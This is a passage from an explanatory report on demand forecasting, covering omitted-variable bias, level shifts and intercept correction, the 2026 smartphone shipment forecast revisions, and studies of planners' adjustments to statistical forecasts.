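sales = 1,000 + 10 × (index − 100) − 15 × (price − 40) + other causes

The price averages $40 with a standard deviation of $2, and each extra dollar reduces sales by 15 filters. Nobody at the firm follows the housing index, but the sales manager tends to offer discounts when inquiries pick up, which is often when many people are moving house. As a result, the price and the index have a correlation of −0.5.

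If the firm fits a regression on price alone, least squares gives, on average:

fitted weight = true weight + b × (covariance of price and index ÷ variance of price)

Here b is the weight of the omitted index, 10 filters per point. The covariance of price and the index is −0.5 × 2 × 8 = −8 and the variance of price is 4, so the fitted weight of price is −15 + 10 × (−8/4) = −35. The extra −20 is the *omitted-variable bias*. It would be zero if the index had no effect on sales or no correlation with price, but a longer sales record doesn't reduce it.

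With a weight of −35, the firm would expect a permanent price rise of $2 to reduce monthly sales by 70 filters, when the true reduction is 30. It still forecasts better with this weight than with the true weight of −15, because a low price is also a sign that people are moving house. The typical error is 92 filters with −35 and 100 with −15.

Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011) show in *The sense and non-sense of holdout sample validation* that this holds generally. Biased least-squares weights forecast new data better than corrected weights do, as long as the predictors and the omitted causes are still related as before. In the web appendix, they derive the opposite result for data in which that relation has ended. In a test on past sales, the filter firm's weight of −35 would do better than −15. But if the firm then began to set its prices by a fixed schedule, its typical error would be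 108 filters with −35 and still 100 with −15.

The bias can reverse the sign of a weight. Train operators raise fares when they expect high demand, and in *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series* (2024) two models fitted to such data predicted that higher fares would increase demand.

*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) used several models to predict how grocery sales would respond to a 10% price rise. For snack crackers, Chronos-2 forecast sales most accurately, with an error of 37% of sales, but it predicted that the price rise would lower sales in only 83% of cases. An econometric method designed to isolate the effect of price predicted lower sales every time, although its forecast error was 46%. Omitted demand may not be the main reason for the wrong predictions. If shops discount more deeply in busy weeks, leaving out demand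 makes shoppers look too sensitive to price rather than indifferent to it. The paper also counted predictions of unchanged sales as wrong.

Their simulated data on facial tissues give clearer evidence because they knew the true effect of price. When discounts deepened with hidden demand, more data generally improved the forecasts, but the models' estimates of the price effect stayed just as inaccurate or got worse. When prices did not depend on hidden demand, more data generally improved both the forecasts and the price estimates.

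Sales forecasts become less accurate when a firm changes how it sets prices. Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, simulated about 4,500 items at an online fashion shop that cut prices whenever stock was selling too slowly. A neural network trained on these sales had an average error of 11.5 units over the next five weeks if the shop kept its pricing rule, and 16.3 units under other discounts between 0% and 50%. A model built to separate the effect of discounts from other causes had errors of 10.0 and 12.4 units. Part of the increase in error may come from discounts that were rare in the training data. A firm is more likely to change its pricing rule within a year than within five weeks.

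An analyst who suspects an omitted variable but can't measure it can still put an upper limit on how large the bias could be. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, show how to calculate this limit from a judgment about the most the variable could explain. Their method also works for machine-learning models that don't give each predictor a single weight.

### When the average of the omitted variable moves

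Leave price aside again, and suppose that sales depend on an omitted variable z with weight b. The firm's model has no z in it, but its constant includes the average effect of z, because the firm fitted the model to past sales. If the mean of z then moves from m to m*, average sales move with it and the forecast does not:

average error = (a + b × m*) − (a + b × m) = b × (m* − m)

Here a stands for everything else that determines average sales. If the housing index falls from an average of 100 to an average of 85, the error is 10 × (85 − 100) = −150, so the firm forecasts 150 too many filters each month.

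A lasting change like this in a series' average is called a *level shift*, or a location shift in econometrics. Before the shift, the firm's forecasts were too high about as often as too low, so the errors largely canceled over a year. After the shift, the errors add up, and in twelve months the firm would order about 1,800 filters too many, or two months' sales.

Predictors that remain in the model can absorb part of a shift in a left-out variable, as long as they move with it. In the earlier example, leaving out mortgage approvals, which add 2 filters per point, raised the weight on home sales by 1.9. When both indexes fall by 20 points, the larger weight accounts for 38 of the 40 filters lost through approvals, so the forecast is only 2 filters too high. When approvals alone fall by 20 points, the forecast is 40 filters too high.

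### Failure with the variable included

Including the right variable is no guarantee against such errors. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, analyze models in which part of each month's sales carries over to the next:

sales = constant + c × last month's sales + b × z + shock

Sales in this model settle around a long-run average of (constant + b × mean of z) ÷ (1 − c). Hendry and Mizon trace forecast failure, meaning large errors that persist in one direction, mainly to changes in that average.

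They compare a model that includes z and is given its true future values with a model that omits z. After a change in the economy, the models' average one-month errors differ by exactly b × (m* − m). If the mean of z hasn't changed, both models have the same average error, though the errors of the model with z vary less. The same is true at longer horizons.

In practice, a firm has to forecast z, and including z reduces the average error only if that forecast is nearer to the new mean of z than the old mean is. When the housing index drops from 100 to 85, a firm that omits the index forecasts 150 filters too many. A firm that includes it forecasts 100 too many if it expects an index of 95, and 250 too many if it expects a housing boom and an index of 110.

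Hendry and Mizon show that a model can fail even when it includes z, the firm knows all future values of z, and the mean of z stays the same. Suppose the filter firm sells by subscription. Each month it retains 70% of last month's sales and adds 300 filters for new customers, a figure it knows in advance. Sales average 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000. If the retained share falls to 60%, the average falls to 300 ÷ 0.4 = 750. A forecast made just before the change is 100 filters too high for the first month and 250 too high for the twelfth, even though the firm forecast sales to new customers correctly.

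This happens because the number of new customers is not zero on average. Hendry and Mizon show this with simulated data in which each value depends on 50% of the previous value and on another variable, z. They fitted models to 100 periods, raised the carry-over to 75%, and made five one-step forecasts. When the series averaged zero, the forecasts stayed within their error bands, whether or not the model included z. When z averaged 5, the change raised the series' long-run average from 10 to 20, and the forecasts failed. Including z and its known future values made little difference.

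In a follow-up, *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, Hendry and Mizon (2012) left z out of the model while halving the simulated economy's carry-over from 80% to 40% and raising its constant from 10 to 50. The changes to the economy offset each other, so its long-run average stayed at 100 and the forecasts did not fail. When halving the carry-over instead lowered the average from 50 to 17, even the model with the right variables failed badly. The graphs in both papers show single random draws, but the algebra leads to the same conclusion.

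A firm choosing which variables to track should therefore ask which ones could move to a new average and stay there. Weather affects ice cream sales every week, but the average weather for a given month changes slowly. A competitor's entry may not have affected past sales, but it can lower average sales for years.

### Why the damage grows with the horizon

Suppose, for illustration, that a level shift has a 3% chance of occurring in any month. The chance of at least one within h months is 1 − 0.97^h, which gives 3% for one month, 9% for three, 17% for six and 31% for twelve. If a firm is exposed to five omitted variables, each with an independent 3% chance of shifting in any month, the chance of at least one shift rises to 14% within a month and 84% within a year.

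With a single such variable, 69% of years have no shift. A test on a calm period, such as the one Kim and colleagues ran, therefore largely misses this source of error.

The same shift also causes larger errors in more distant forecasts. The original filter firm forecasts from its latest sales because 70% of any departure from its average of 1,000 carries over to the next month. If average sales fall to 850 and the firm keeps its old equation, recent sales near 850 lead it to forecast 895 for next month, which is 45 filters too high. The forecast for three months ahead is 99 too high, for six months 132, and for twelve months 148. Someone who checks only the next-month forecasts would therefore see an error less than a third as large as the one in the twelve-month forecast.

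Updating the forecast every month doesn't undo decisions already made. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) points out that customers today buy from stock that was ordered under earlier conditions. If the filter firm commits in January to buying a year of materials and the housing market turns in March, a better forecast in April can change only the orders the firm hasn't yet placed.

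### Repairs and their cost

Once a firm notices a shift, it can correct its forecasts without knowing the cause. The simplest method is *intercept correction*, which adds the average of the most recent errors to the next forecast. If the firm's last four forecasts were 150 filters too high on average, it lowers the next one by 150.

Recent errors are also partly due to chance, and the correction carries that part into the new forecast. The table shows the typical error of one-month forecasts for a firm that always starts from 1,000 filters. The shift lowers average sales by 150. Apart from the shift, the firm's errors are independent, with a typical size of 100.

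| Recent errors averaged | No shift | 1 month after the shift | 4 months after | 16 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 100 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Last 1 | 141 | 141 | 141 | 141 |
| Last 4 | 112 | 159 | 112 | 112 |
| Last 16 | 103 | 174 | 153 | 103 |

Correcting forecasts by the latest error alone removes the bias from a shift at once, but it makes them 41% less accurate when nothing has changed. Correcting by the average of the last sixteen errors makes them only 3% less accurate when nothing has changed, but four months after a shift it has removed only a quarter of the bias.

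Another repair is to forecast from the latest level instead of the old average. Hendry and Mizon (2012) take the latest value and add a fraction of the latest change. In one of their simulations, with a model that omitted z, this cut the typical error from 3.8 to 2.0 over the nine forecasts after the first miss. In a simulation without a shift, it raised the error from 0.87 to 1.0.

Hendry and Mizon also applied this method to British GDP during the financial crisis. Over five quarters in 2008 and early 2009, it roughly halved the typical error of a standard model. They describe the loss of accuracy from using such a method unnecessarily as relatively small. But over the years before 2008, to which they had fitted the standard model, the method made the typical error about 60% larger.

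The added error is larger still for a twelve-month forecast. The original filter firm has a typical twelve-month error of 140 filters if nothing shifts. If it assumes that sales will stay at their latest level, the error is 197, because the latest month's sales are partly due to chance. After a shift of 150 filters, the old model has an error of 204, so switching to the latest level barely reduces the error. Using the average of the last twelve months' sales would give an error of 163, but the firm has to wait a year after the shift before all twelve months reflect the new level.

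Some forecasting methods adjust to a new level without a separate correction, while others do not. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) explains the difference for electricity demand, which dropped abruptly in March 2020. A model that returns to a fixed average has a permanent error after a shift. If the weights on past values add up to one, as in simple exponential smoothing, the forecast gradually moves to the new level.

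How fast this happens depends on which months the method uses. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated twelve-year monthly series and added one level shift to each, three times the standard deviation of a typical series. They compared forecasts of the last 18 months with and without the shift, using automatic exponential smoothing, a seasonal naive forecast and a small neural network that used only the latest 18 months of data. A shift six months before the forecast did far less harm to exponential smoothing than to the other two methods, but any earlier shift still made its forecasts slightly less accurate. The seasonal naive forecast became less accurate only when the shift fell within the last year of data. Shifts within the neural network's 18-month window strongly affected its forecasts, while earlier ones had almost no effect.

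### Grocery sales under structural change

Real sales rarely contain such a clean break. Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien (2019), in *Forecasting retailer product sales in the presence of structural change*, tested ways to correct forecasts for 1,831 products in 28 categories at American grocery stores. They focused mainly on gradual changes in how shoppers respond to prices and promotions, for instance in a recession or after a competitor such as Aldi opens stores nearby. Retailers seldom have data on these causes, so their models leave them out.

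The researchers fitted a regression for each product to 160 weeks of data. Each regression used the product's own recent sales, prices and promotions, those of selected competitors, and the calendar. The researchers forecast sales up to eight weeks ahead from each of 18 dates, treating planned prices and promotions as known.

Huang and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first was intercept correction, using the average of the last 16 weekly errors. The second fitted the same regression to ten different stretches of history, from the latest 160 weeks down to the latest 142, and averaged the forecasts. This averaging gives recent weeks more influence without estimating the size of any shift. They also ran a common retail method, which smooths sales in ordinary weeks and adds the extra sales from the last promotion when a new one is due. The table gives scaled errors for forecasts one to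 eight weeks ahead.

| Method | All weeks | Weeks with a promotion | Weeks without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common retail method | 0.775 | 1.915 | 0.609 |
| Regression | 0.692 | 1.294 | 0.604 |
| Regression, ten histories averaged | 0.690 | 1.289 | 0.602 |
| Regression, intercept corrected | 0.690 | 1.316 | 0.598 |

Replacing the common method with the regression reduced the error by 11%. Adding either repair reduced it by a further 0.2% to 0.3%. Intercept correction reduced the error in ordinary weeks but increased it in weeks with promotions, probably because promotions make sales so variable that the average of recent errors is mostly noise.

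Its advantage over the plain regression also shrank at longer horizons. It cut the error by 1.0% for one week ahead, 0.7% over the first four weeks and 0.3% over the first eight. The test did not cover the longer horizons over which firms order raw materials or plan the year.

Level shifts may still harm forecasts even though the gains were small. The regression already included the previous two weeks' sales, so it could partly adjust to a new level. The ten histories were also nearly identical, since the shortest contained 142 of the 160 weeks. And the average gain over 1,831 products can be small even if the few whose sales had shifted benefited greatly.

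Results differed widely between categories. Intercept correction reduced the error by about 5% for milk and peanut butter but raised it by a similar amount for hot dogs and by 4% for soup. It helped in about half of the categories, while averaging over histories helped in about two-thirds, though usually by less.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,605 products from 28 other stores. Intercept correction worked somewhat better there, reducing the error by 1.0% over all weeks and by 2.7% in weeks without a promotion. They also tried correcting the intercept in ordinary weeks and averaging over histories in promoted ones. This combination had a scaled error of 0.7588, compared with 0.7592 for intercept correction alone.

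## Why is a missing variable so hard to find in advance?

Repairs such as intercept correction start only after the forecasts have gone wrong. A firm would do better to include the missing variable in its model beforehand, but four obstacles make it hard to find. The effect of a variable that stayed constant in the past does not appear in the sales records, there are too many candidates to search, some causes are new, and a shift that has already begun is hard to distinguish from random variation.

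### A variable that stood still

Suppose the housing index had stayed at exactly 100 throughout the water-filter firm's five years of records. As before, z is the index, b its weight, m its average and a everything else that determines average sales:

sales = a + b × z + other causes = (a + b × m) + other causes

The firm can estimate only the sum in brackets, which is 1,000. A constant of 0 with 10 filters per index point fits the records exactly as well as a constant of 1,000 with no effect from the index, so the firm can't tell from the records whether housing matters. Until the index moves, its forecasts are as accurate as those of a rival who knows the true weight.

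The index's effect is hard to estimate even if the index moves a little. If its standard deviation had been 1 point instead of 8, the standard error of its estimated weight would have been 7.7 filters instead of 1.0. A firm that had thought to test the index would more likely than not have dropped it, even with the lenient 16% test.

*Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) gives a general result for omitted variables that do vary. Suppose sales depend on many causes and on chance, and the firm tracks only some of those causes. If it makes the best possible use of the variables it tracks, its forecast errors average zero whatever values those variables take. The forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but the firm can't use the tracked variables to predict whether the next forecast will be too high or too low. It can find the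 missing variable only by looking at other data. The proof assumes that the underlying distributions stay the same, which is no longer true after a level shift.

### What the standard tests can detect

Real firms seldom make the best possible use of their data, and statistical tests can detect some of what they miss. The simplest tests check the *residuals*, the errors a model makes on the past data it was fitted to. If the firm leaves out a housing index that carries 80% of its departure from average into the next month, and the other causes are unrelated from month to month, successive residuals have a correlation of about 0.5. Over 60 months, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation as high as 0.25.

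The firm then knows that something persistent is missing, but not what it is. The usual fix is to add last month's sales as a predictor, but this removes most of the pattern in the forecast errors, which was the evidence that something was missing. The 70% carry-over in the original filter model could itself reflect a slow-moving variable that nobody tracked.

The RESET test, which the economist James Ramsey introduced in 1969, adds powers of the model's own fitted values, such as their squares and cubes, to the regression. If these improve the fit by more than chance would, the model probably has the wrong shape. The test can catch a curved relationship that the analyst modeled as a straight line. Analysts also use it to look for omitted variables, but it detects one only if the variable's average has a curved relationship with the included predictors. When the filter firm left out the housing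 index, its estimated weight on price moved from −15 to −35. If the index has a straight-line relationship with price, the test can't detect that distortion, however long the record.

Analysts use break tests to look for dates when a model's constant or weights changed. The Chow test compares the fit before and after a date the analyst chooses, and later versions check many dates. All of these tests need data from before and after the change, so analysts commonly skip dates in the first and last 15% of the record, where one side would be too short. With 60 months of sales, that excludes the latest nine months, which matter most for the next forecast.

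Hendry's method adds an indicator variable for every date in the record and keeps only those that pass a strict test. Most economists modeling American food demand from 1929 to 1952 had dropped the early years because their equations did not fit them. Hendry added an indicator for each of those years and found three very large outliers, which he used historical knowledge to trace to a food program during the Great Depression and the end of wartime rationing. The method only works on dates already in the record, so it could not have been used to predict these disruptions.

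Even after a forecast has failed, the size of the error doesn't identify the cause. Hendry and Mizon divide a single error into 19 parts, including a shift in the average, a badly estimated weight and a wrong figure for the latest sales. Any of more than 500,000 combinations of these parts could be responsible, so they conclude that tracing the source "must be nearly impossible". They also note that changes that don't affect the average can be hard to detect at all.

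### Too many candidates

A firm could instead search outside data for anything that moves with its sales. The tire supplier's researchers had 67,851 economic indicators. If none of them had any connection with sales, about 680 would still look like predictors, because a test at the 1% level passes 1% of useless candidates. If the list also contained 20 real predictors and all of them passed, they would make up only 3% of the selection.

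The problem is worse for real economic series, because they tend to move slowly. Two unrelated series that each drift up for a year and then down for a year can easily match by accident. The risk is large even if only 70% of a departure from the usual level of sales, and 80% for each indicator, carries over to the next month. Over the supplier's 66 months of data, about one in six unrelated indicators, or more than 11,000, would then pass the standard 1% test.

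A stricter test reduces the false matches but also discards real predictors. Even if each series' monthly values were independent of one another, keeping the chance of any false match below 1% would require a correlation above about 0.59, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary 1% test. An indicator with a true correlation of 0.4 would pass the ordinary test nearly four times in five and the strict one about one time in fifty.

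Searching a shorter list works better because it produces fewer false matches. The 1,082 indicators that matched the supply chain manager's interview would produce only about 11 at the 1% level. But that list leaves out anything the manager didn't think of. A search of any size also finds only variables that moved with sales in the past, so it can't find one that didn't change during that time.

### Causes with no history

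Some variables show no change in past data because what they measure did not yet exist. Hendry recounts that British births fell by about a third between 1964 and 1977, after the contraceptive pill became available. A pram maker in 1955 could have recorded every birth, wage and price in the country and still had no data on the pill. Hendry also lists credit cards and cash machines among historical shifts.

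This obstacle is easy to exaggerate, because many causes that are new to one firm have already affected another. A grocer that has never competed with Aldi can find out what happened to shops in towns where Aldi opened. It still has to guess which of those towns resembles its own, and it has no way to know when Aldi will open there. Aldi knows the date, but competitors often keep such plans private.

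### Shifts that hide in noise

Suppose a shift has already happened, and average sales at the original filter firm have fallen from 1,000 to 600. The firm's one-month forecasts, which start from the latest sales, are then too high by only 30% of the fall, or 120 filters. With monthly shocks of 100, the average of n monthly errors has a standard error of 100 ÷ √n. The shift stands out by two standard errors when:

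n = (2 × 100 ÷ 120)² = 2.8 months

The table gives the approximate delay for smaller shifts and for a stricter standard.

| Fall in average sales | Average one-month error | Months to reach two standard errors | Months to reach three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 3 | 6 |
| 200 | 60 | 11 | 25 |
| 100 | 30 | 44 | 100 |

A firm that permanently loses a tenth of its sales could therefore take almost four years to confirm the loss from its forecast errors. These delays are somewhat optimistic, since they apply only if the firm knows which month to start counting from, and even then it has only about an even chance of seeing a clear signal by the stated month.

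A looser standard would cause too many false alarms. If a firm checks 1,000 products each month against a threshold of two standard errors, and none of their averages has changed, about 46 will fail the check each month by chance. With a threshold of three standard errors, only about three will fail, but the firm will take more than twice as long to notice a real shift.

A shift that affects many products at once is much easier to detect despite the noise. If 100 products each lose 100 units of average sales and their shocks are independent, the average error across all of them stands out in the first month. Very large shifts are also obvious without a statistical test, as the fall in restaurant sales was in March 2020. The hardest shifts to detect are moderate ones that affect a single product, such as a slow loss of customers to a rival.

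### Classifying what cannot be foreseen

Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated *risk*, where people can measure the probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows from past records roughly what share will, and can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Nobody has comparable records for estimating the chance that a government will ban champagne.

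Hendry distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability:

- **Intrinsic unpredictability** is ordinary chance within a known distribution, like the filter firm's monthly shocks.
- **Instance unpredictability** is an extreme outcome from a distribution known to have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are more common than under the normal distribution.
- **Extrinsic unpredictability** is an unforeseen change in the distribution itself, of which a level shift is the most damaging form.

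In 2009, Spyros Makridakis, Robin Hogarth and Anil Gaba described two categories of uncertainty. *Subway uncertainty* is the routine variation in how long a daily train journey takes, which a commuter can measure and allow for. *Coconut uncertainty* covers events like a coconut falling on a tourist's head and killing him on a beach.

| Event at the filter firm | Knight | Hendry | Makridakis and colleagues |
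|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary weak month | Risk | Intrinsic | Subway |
| One freak month, after which sales recover | Risk, if the firm knows the odds | Instance | Coconut |
| A new rival takes a fifth of sales for good | Uncertainty | Extrinsic | Coconut |

Knight, Makridakis and colleagues, and Hendry disagree most about how to classify a freak month. Knight asks whether anyone can measure the odds of it, while Makridakis and colleagues ask whether it falls outside routine variation. Hendry's scheme is the most useful for forecasting because it separates a freak month from a lasting change in the level of sales. The old forecast is right again once a freak month has passed, but it stays wrong after a lasting change.

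A run of misses helps to distinguish a freak low month from a shift in the average. If a freak low month has a 1% chance, three in a row have a one-in-a-million chance, provided the months are independent. Hendry recalls investment managers complaining during the financial crisis about one very improbable event after another. A single shift in the average explains such a run much better.

Hendry calls extrinsic unpredictability "unknown unknowns". Strictly, an unknown unknown is a cause that nobody making the forecast has thought of. Hendry's definition also covers a shift that people had considered possible but whose date, direction or size they did not foresee. The difference mattered a great deal to forecasters of smartphone sales in 2026.

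### The smartphone forecasts for 2026

Every smartphone needs memory chips, but in 2025 chip makers began to favor AI data centers. From April, large Korean and American suppliers announced plans to cut or stop production of LPDDR4X, a type of memory common in cheaper phones, according to DQIndia's *Transition between DRAM generations drives diverging 3Q25 price trends*. On July 17, the market research firm TrendForce reported in *Tightening of LPDDR4X Supply Drives Up Prices* (2025) that higher memory prices were forcing some brands out of budget phones and might reduce smartphone sales. By August 11, in *DDR4 and LPDDR4 Supply Tightens Sharply in 2H25* (2025), it expected LPDDR4X prices to rise 38% to 43% in one quarter, the largest increase in nearly a decade.

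Sixteen days later the research company International Data Corporation (IDC) published its own outlook, *Worldwide Smartphone Market Forecast to Grow 1% in 2025* (2025). IDC expected growth to continue into 2026. The announcement covers tariffs, Chinese subsidies and folding phones, but not memory.

The table shows how IDC's forecasts changed. The figures are for shipments, the phones that manufacturers send out for sale, compared with the year before.

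| Date of forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | +1.2% | |
| December 2, 2025 | −0.9% | |
| February 26, 2026 | −12.9% | +2% |
| May 26, 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% |
| August 26, 2026 | −16.7% | |
| December 2026 | −14% | −12.6% |

Memory is first given as a reason in December 2025, when Popal, Reith and Scarsella (2025) cut the 2026 forecast by 2.1 percentage points in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025*. They attributed the cut to the memory shortage and to Apple's decision to move its next basic iPhone from autumn 2026 to early 2027. They expected Apple's shipments to fall by 4.2%, which alone would lower the world total by about 0.8 points. The estimated effect of memory was therefore small.

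Other forecasters reached similar figures. In November, TrendForce had already lowered its forecast for 2026 phone production from 0.1% growth to a 2% decline. Counterpoint Research cut its forecast from 0.45% growth to a 2.1% decline, according to *Chip Crunch to Curb Smartphone Output in 2026, Researcher Says* (2025). TechInsights, which also knew of the component shortage, slightly raised its forecast and expected a flat 2026 in *Global Smartphone Shipments Forecast by Vendor by Region by Quarter* (2025). Three days later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* (2025) warned that further cuts to shipment forecasts seemed unavoidable.

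By the end of February, forecasts had worsened sharply. Popal and Jeronimo (2026) compared the shortage to a tsunami in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*. A day later, Counterpoint's *Smartphone Shipments in 2026 to See Sharpest Decline on Record* (2026) forecast a 12.4% fall. Of the forecasts made early in the year, TrendForce's came closest to allowing for the eventual scale of the decline. It predicted a 10% fall in production, with a bad case of 15% or more, as reported in TelecomLead's *Rising Memory Prices to Slash Global Smartphone Production in 2026*.

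The forecasters had badly underestimated the price rise. In December, Counterpoint thought memory prices could climb another 40% by the middle of 2026 (ICT Business, *Counterpoint Revised Down Its 2026 Smartphone Forecasts*). By August, phone makers were paying more than four times as much for memory as a year earlier (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*).

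IDC's phone forecast for 2026 fell by about 15 points between its last version before December 2025 and the one reported a year later in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Only 2.1 of those points came when IDC first named memory as a cause. The other 13, or roughly 160 million phones, came afterwards, when everyone in the industry knew about the shortage. Most of the error therefore came from failing to forecast a known variable and its effect on buyers, rather than from leaving the variable out.

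Knowing the cause did not make later forecasts reliable either. In August 2026, Popal and colleagues expected shipments in the second half of the year to fall by 27.2%. Third-quarter shipments fell by 22%, a record drop but smaller than the one forecast for the half-year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Within about nine months, the forecast for 2027 changed from modest growth to a 12.6% fall. Counterpoint also underestimated how long the slump would last. Its analyst Yang Wang said in November that the industry had first expected 2026 to be the low point, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

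### Known to somebody

An unknown unknown is always unknown to someone in particular, and that person is often poorly placed to learn about it. The smartphone case only partly supports the idea that most unknown unknowns were known to somebody and the forecaster simply didn't ask. Chip suppliers knew about their production cuts when they announced them, and TrendForce connected higher memory prices with phone sales six weeks before IDC predicted growth. Apple presumably knew its own launch schedule before any outside analyst did.

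But the warnings were less clear at the time than they seem now. In July, TrendForce described a shortage of an old type of memory and expected prices to ease as brands moved to a newer one. A phone analyst who read that could reasonably have treated it as a temporary problem for cheap models. Before November, TrendForce itself was still forecasting slight growth in phone production.

Tariffs were another danger in the news. In August, IDC called them a source of high uncertainty but, for the moment, "just background noise" for most phone makers. By December, TechInsights was citing eased tariff concerns as a reason to raise its forecast. An analyst who had cut the 2026 forecast for every danger in the news would have cut it for tariffs too. Suppose an industry receives 50 plausible warnings a year and two of them come true. Someone will have predicted each of those two, but a firm that acts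 on all 50 will be wrong 48 times. Picking out the two in advance is the same problem as picking 20 real predictors out of 700 apparent ones.

People may also know about a change without knowing what it will do. Hendry notes that people rarely foresaw the implications of the technologies and policies on his list. In the smartphone case, none of these forecasters predicted in 2025 that memory costs would quadruple or that shipments would fall by more than a tenth. If IDC had taken the chip analysts' warnings into account in August, it would probably have published something like its December forecast three months early, and that forecast would still have been about 13 points too high.

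## Can planners or language models supply what the model leaves out?

Many companies let planners change statistical forecasts. A planner may know that a supermarket chain is about to drop the product, which past sales can't show. Downward changes usually improve accuracy, while upward changes often reduce it. Language models can now adjust forecasts for coming events that someone describes to them. There is much less evidence that either people or language models can improve a forecast by thinking of a cause nobody has mentioned.

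### When planners' changes help

The best-known study of such changes, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. At three of the companies, planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate.

An earlier working paper on the project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes how the four companies made their forecasts. Three made drugs, food and household products and forecast monthly sales. The fourth, a retailer, forecast weekly sales. At each company, a program produced forecasts from past sales. Staff from marketing, sales and production then met to revise them, using promotion plans, weather forecasts and news about customers. The manufacturers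 changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

| Change | Wrong direction | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 28% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 51% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 21% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, sales exceeded the original forecast no more than about half the time. These forecasts had a median error of zero before the changes and were typically 39% too high afterwards. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but raised the average error from 29% to 40%, because some of the increases were far too large.

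Planners probably make a large change only when they have firm information. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half.

All these forecasts were for the next month or week. Planners tend to make more and larger changes as the sale approaches. By then, a firm that had to order its materials six months ahead can no longer act on what the planners know.

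The newest large study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favorable to planners. It pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecast value added is the improvement from changing the statistical forecast. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to make the forecast worse, and large downward changes were the most useful. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the program lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues with little or no predictive value.

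Planners can still be worth having if they raise profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the forecasts fed into an inventory program raised profit by 4.92% on average. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. Better accuracy did not necessarily bring higher profit. If running out of a part costs a shop more than holding a spare one, a slightly high forecast may be more profitable than an accurate one.

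### Why the changes go wrong

Optimism is the most consistent problem. A manager who has planned a promotion expects it to succeed, and sales staff may want plenty of stock. In an earlier survey that the working paper cites, 92% of forecasters at a multinational thought company politics influenced their forecasts. Bad timing doesn't seem to explain the errors. If planners foresaw the right event but expected it a month early, their next change should usually be right. But when the manufacturers' planners followed a wrong change with an upward one, the second was wrong 43% of the time, more often than upward changes in general. In some laboratory tasks, though, people consistently underestimate promotions.

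Planners also react to noise. Suppose the water-filter firm sells 1,200 filters in a month. Its correct forecast for the next month is 1,140, but a planner who mistakes those sales for the start of a trend might raise it to 1,300. The typical error would rise from 100 filters to 189. In laboratory studies, people make such changes even when they have no extra information. Lim and O'Connor (1995), whom the working paper cites, found that people kept making them even when a screen showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

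Planners can overlook useful information in their own records. Once the researchers removed extreme cases, past sales, forecasts and errors explained about three-quarters of the variation in the error that remained after the retailer's planners raised a forecast. More than half of the previous week's error tended to recur. A simple correction for recent errors would probably have helped more than the meeting did.

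Planners can also mistakenly count the same promotion twice. Suppose the filter firm's model already raises its forecast from 1,000 filters to 1,300 because of a promotion. A planner who hears about the promotion and adds another 300 will forecast 1,600. *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts* (Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes, 2023) tested this in laboratory experiments modeled on a British retailer. When the statistical forecast already included the promotion, participants tended to misread the accompanying information and change the forecast too much, which reduced accuracy. They also paid most attention to the current forecast and the increase in sales from the latest promotion, and ignored information about earlier promotions.

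A firm can avoid some of these mistakes by putting regular events into the model. Abolghasemi, Eshragh and colleagues (2019), in *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events*, did this for promotions at two large Australian food and drink companies. Their model was more accurate than the companies' existing practice, which relied heavily on judgment. Planners could then limit their changes to less regular events.

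Letting planners choose the events themselves has worked less well. The thesis *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021) examined planners who could add variables for special events to a retailer's model. They could identify important ones, but not consistently, and they added too many. But in an experiment where the software broke the available information into parts for people to assess separately, participants made fewer and smaller changes, and their forecasts improved.

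Another option is to correct the forecasts after planners change them. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that using a statistical procedure to remove planners' usual bias made these forecasts more accurate.

### Telling a language model about coming events

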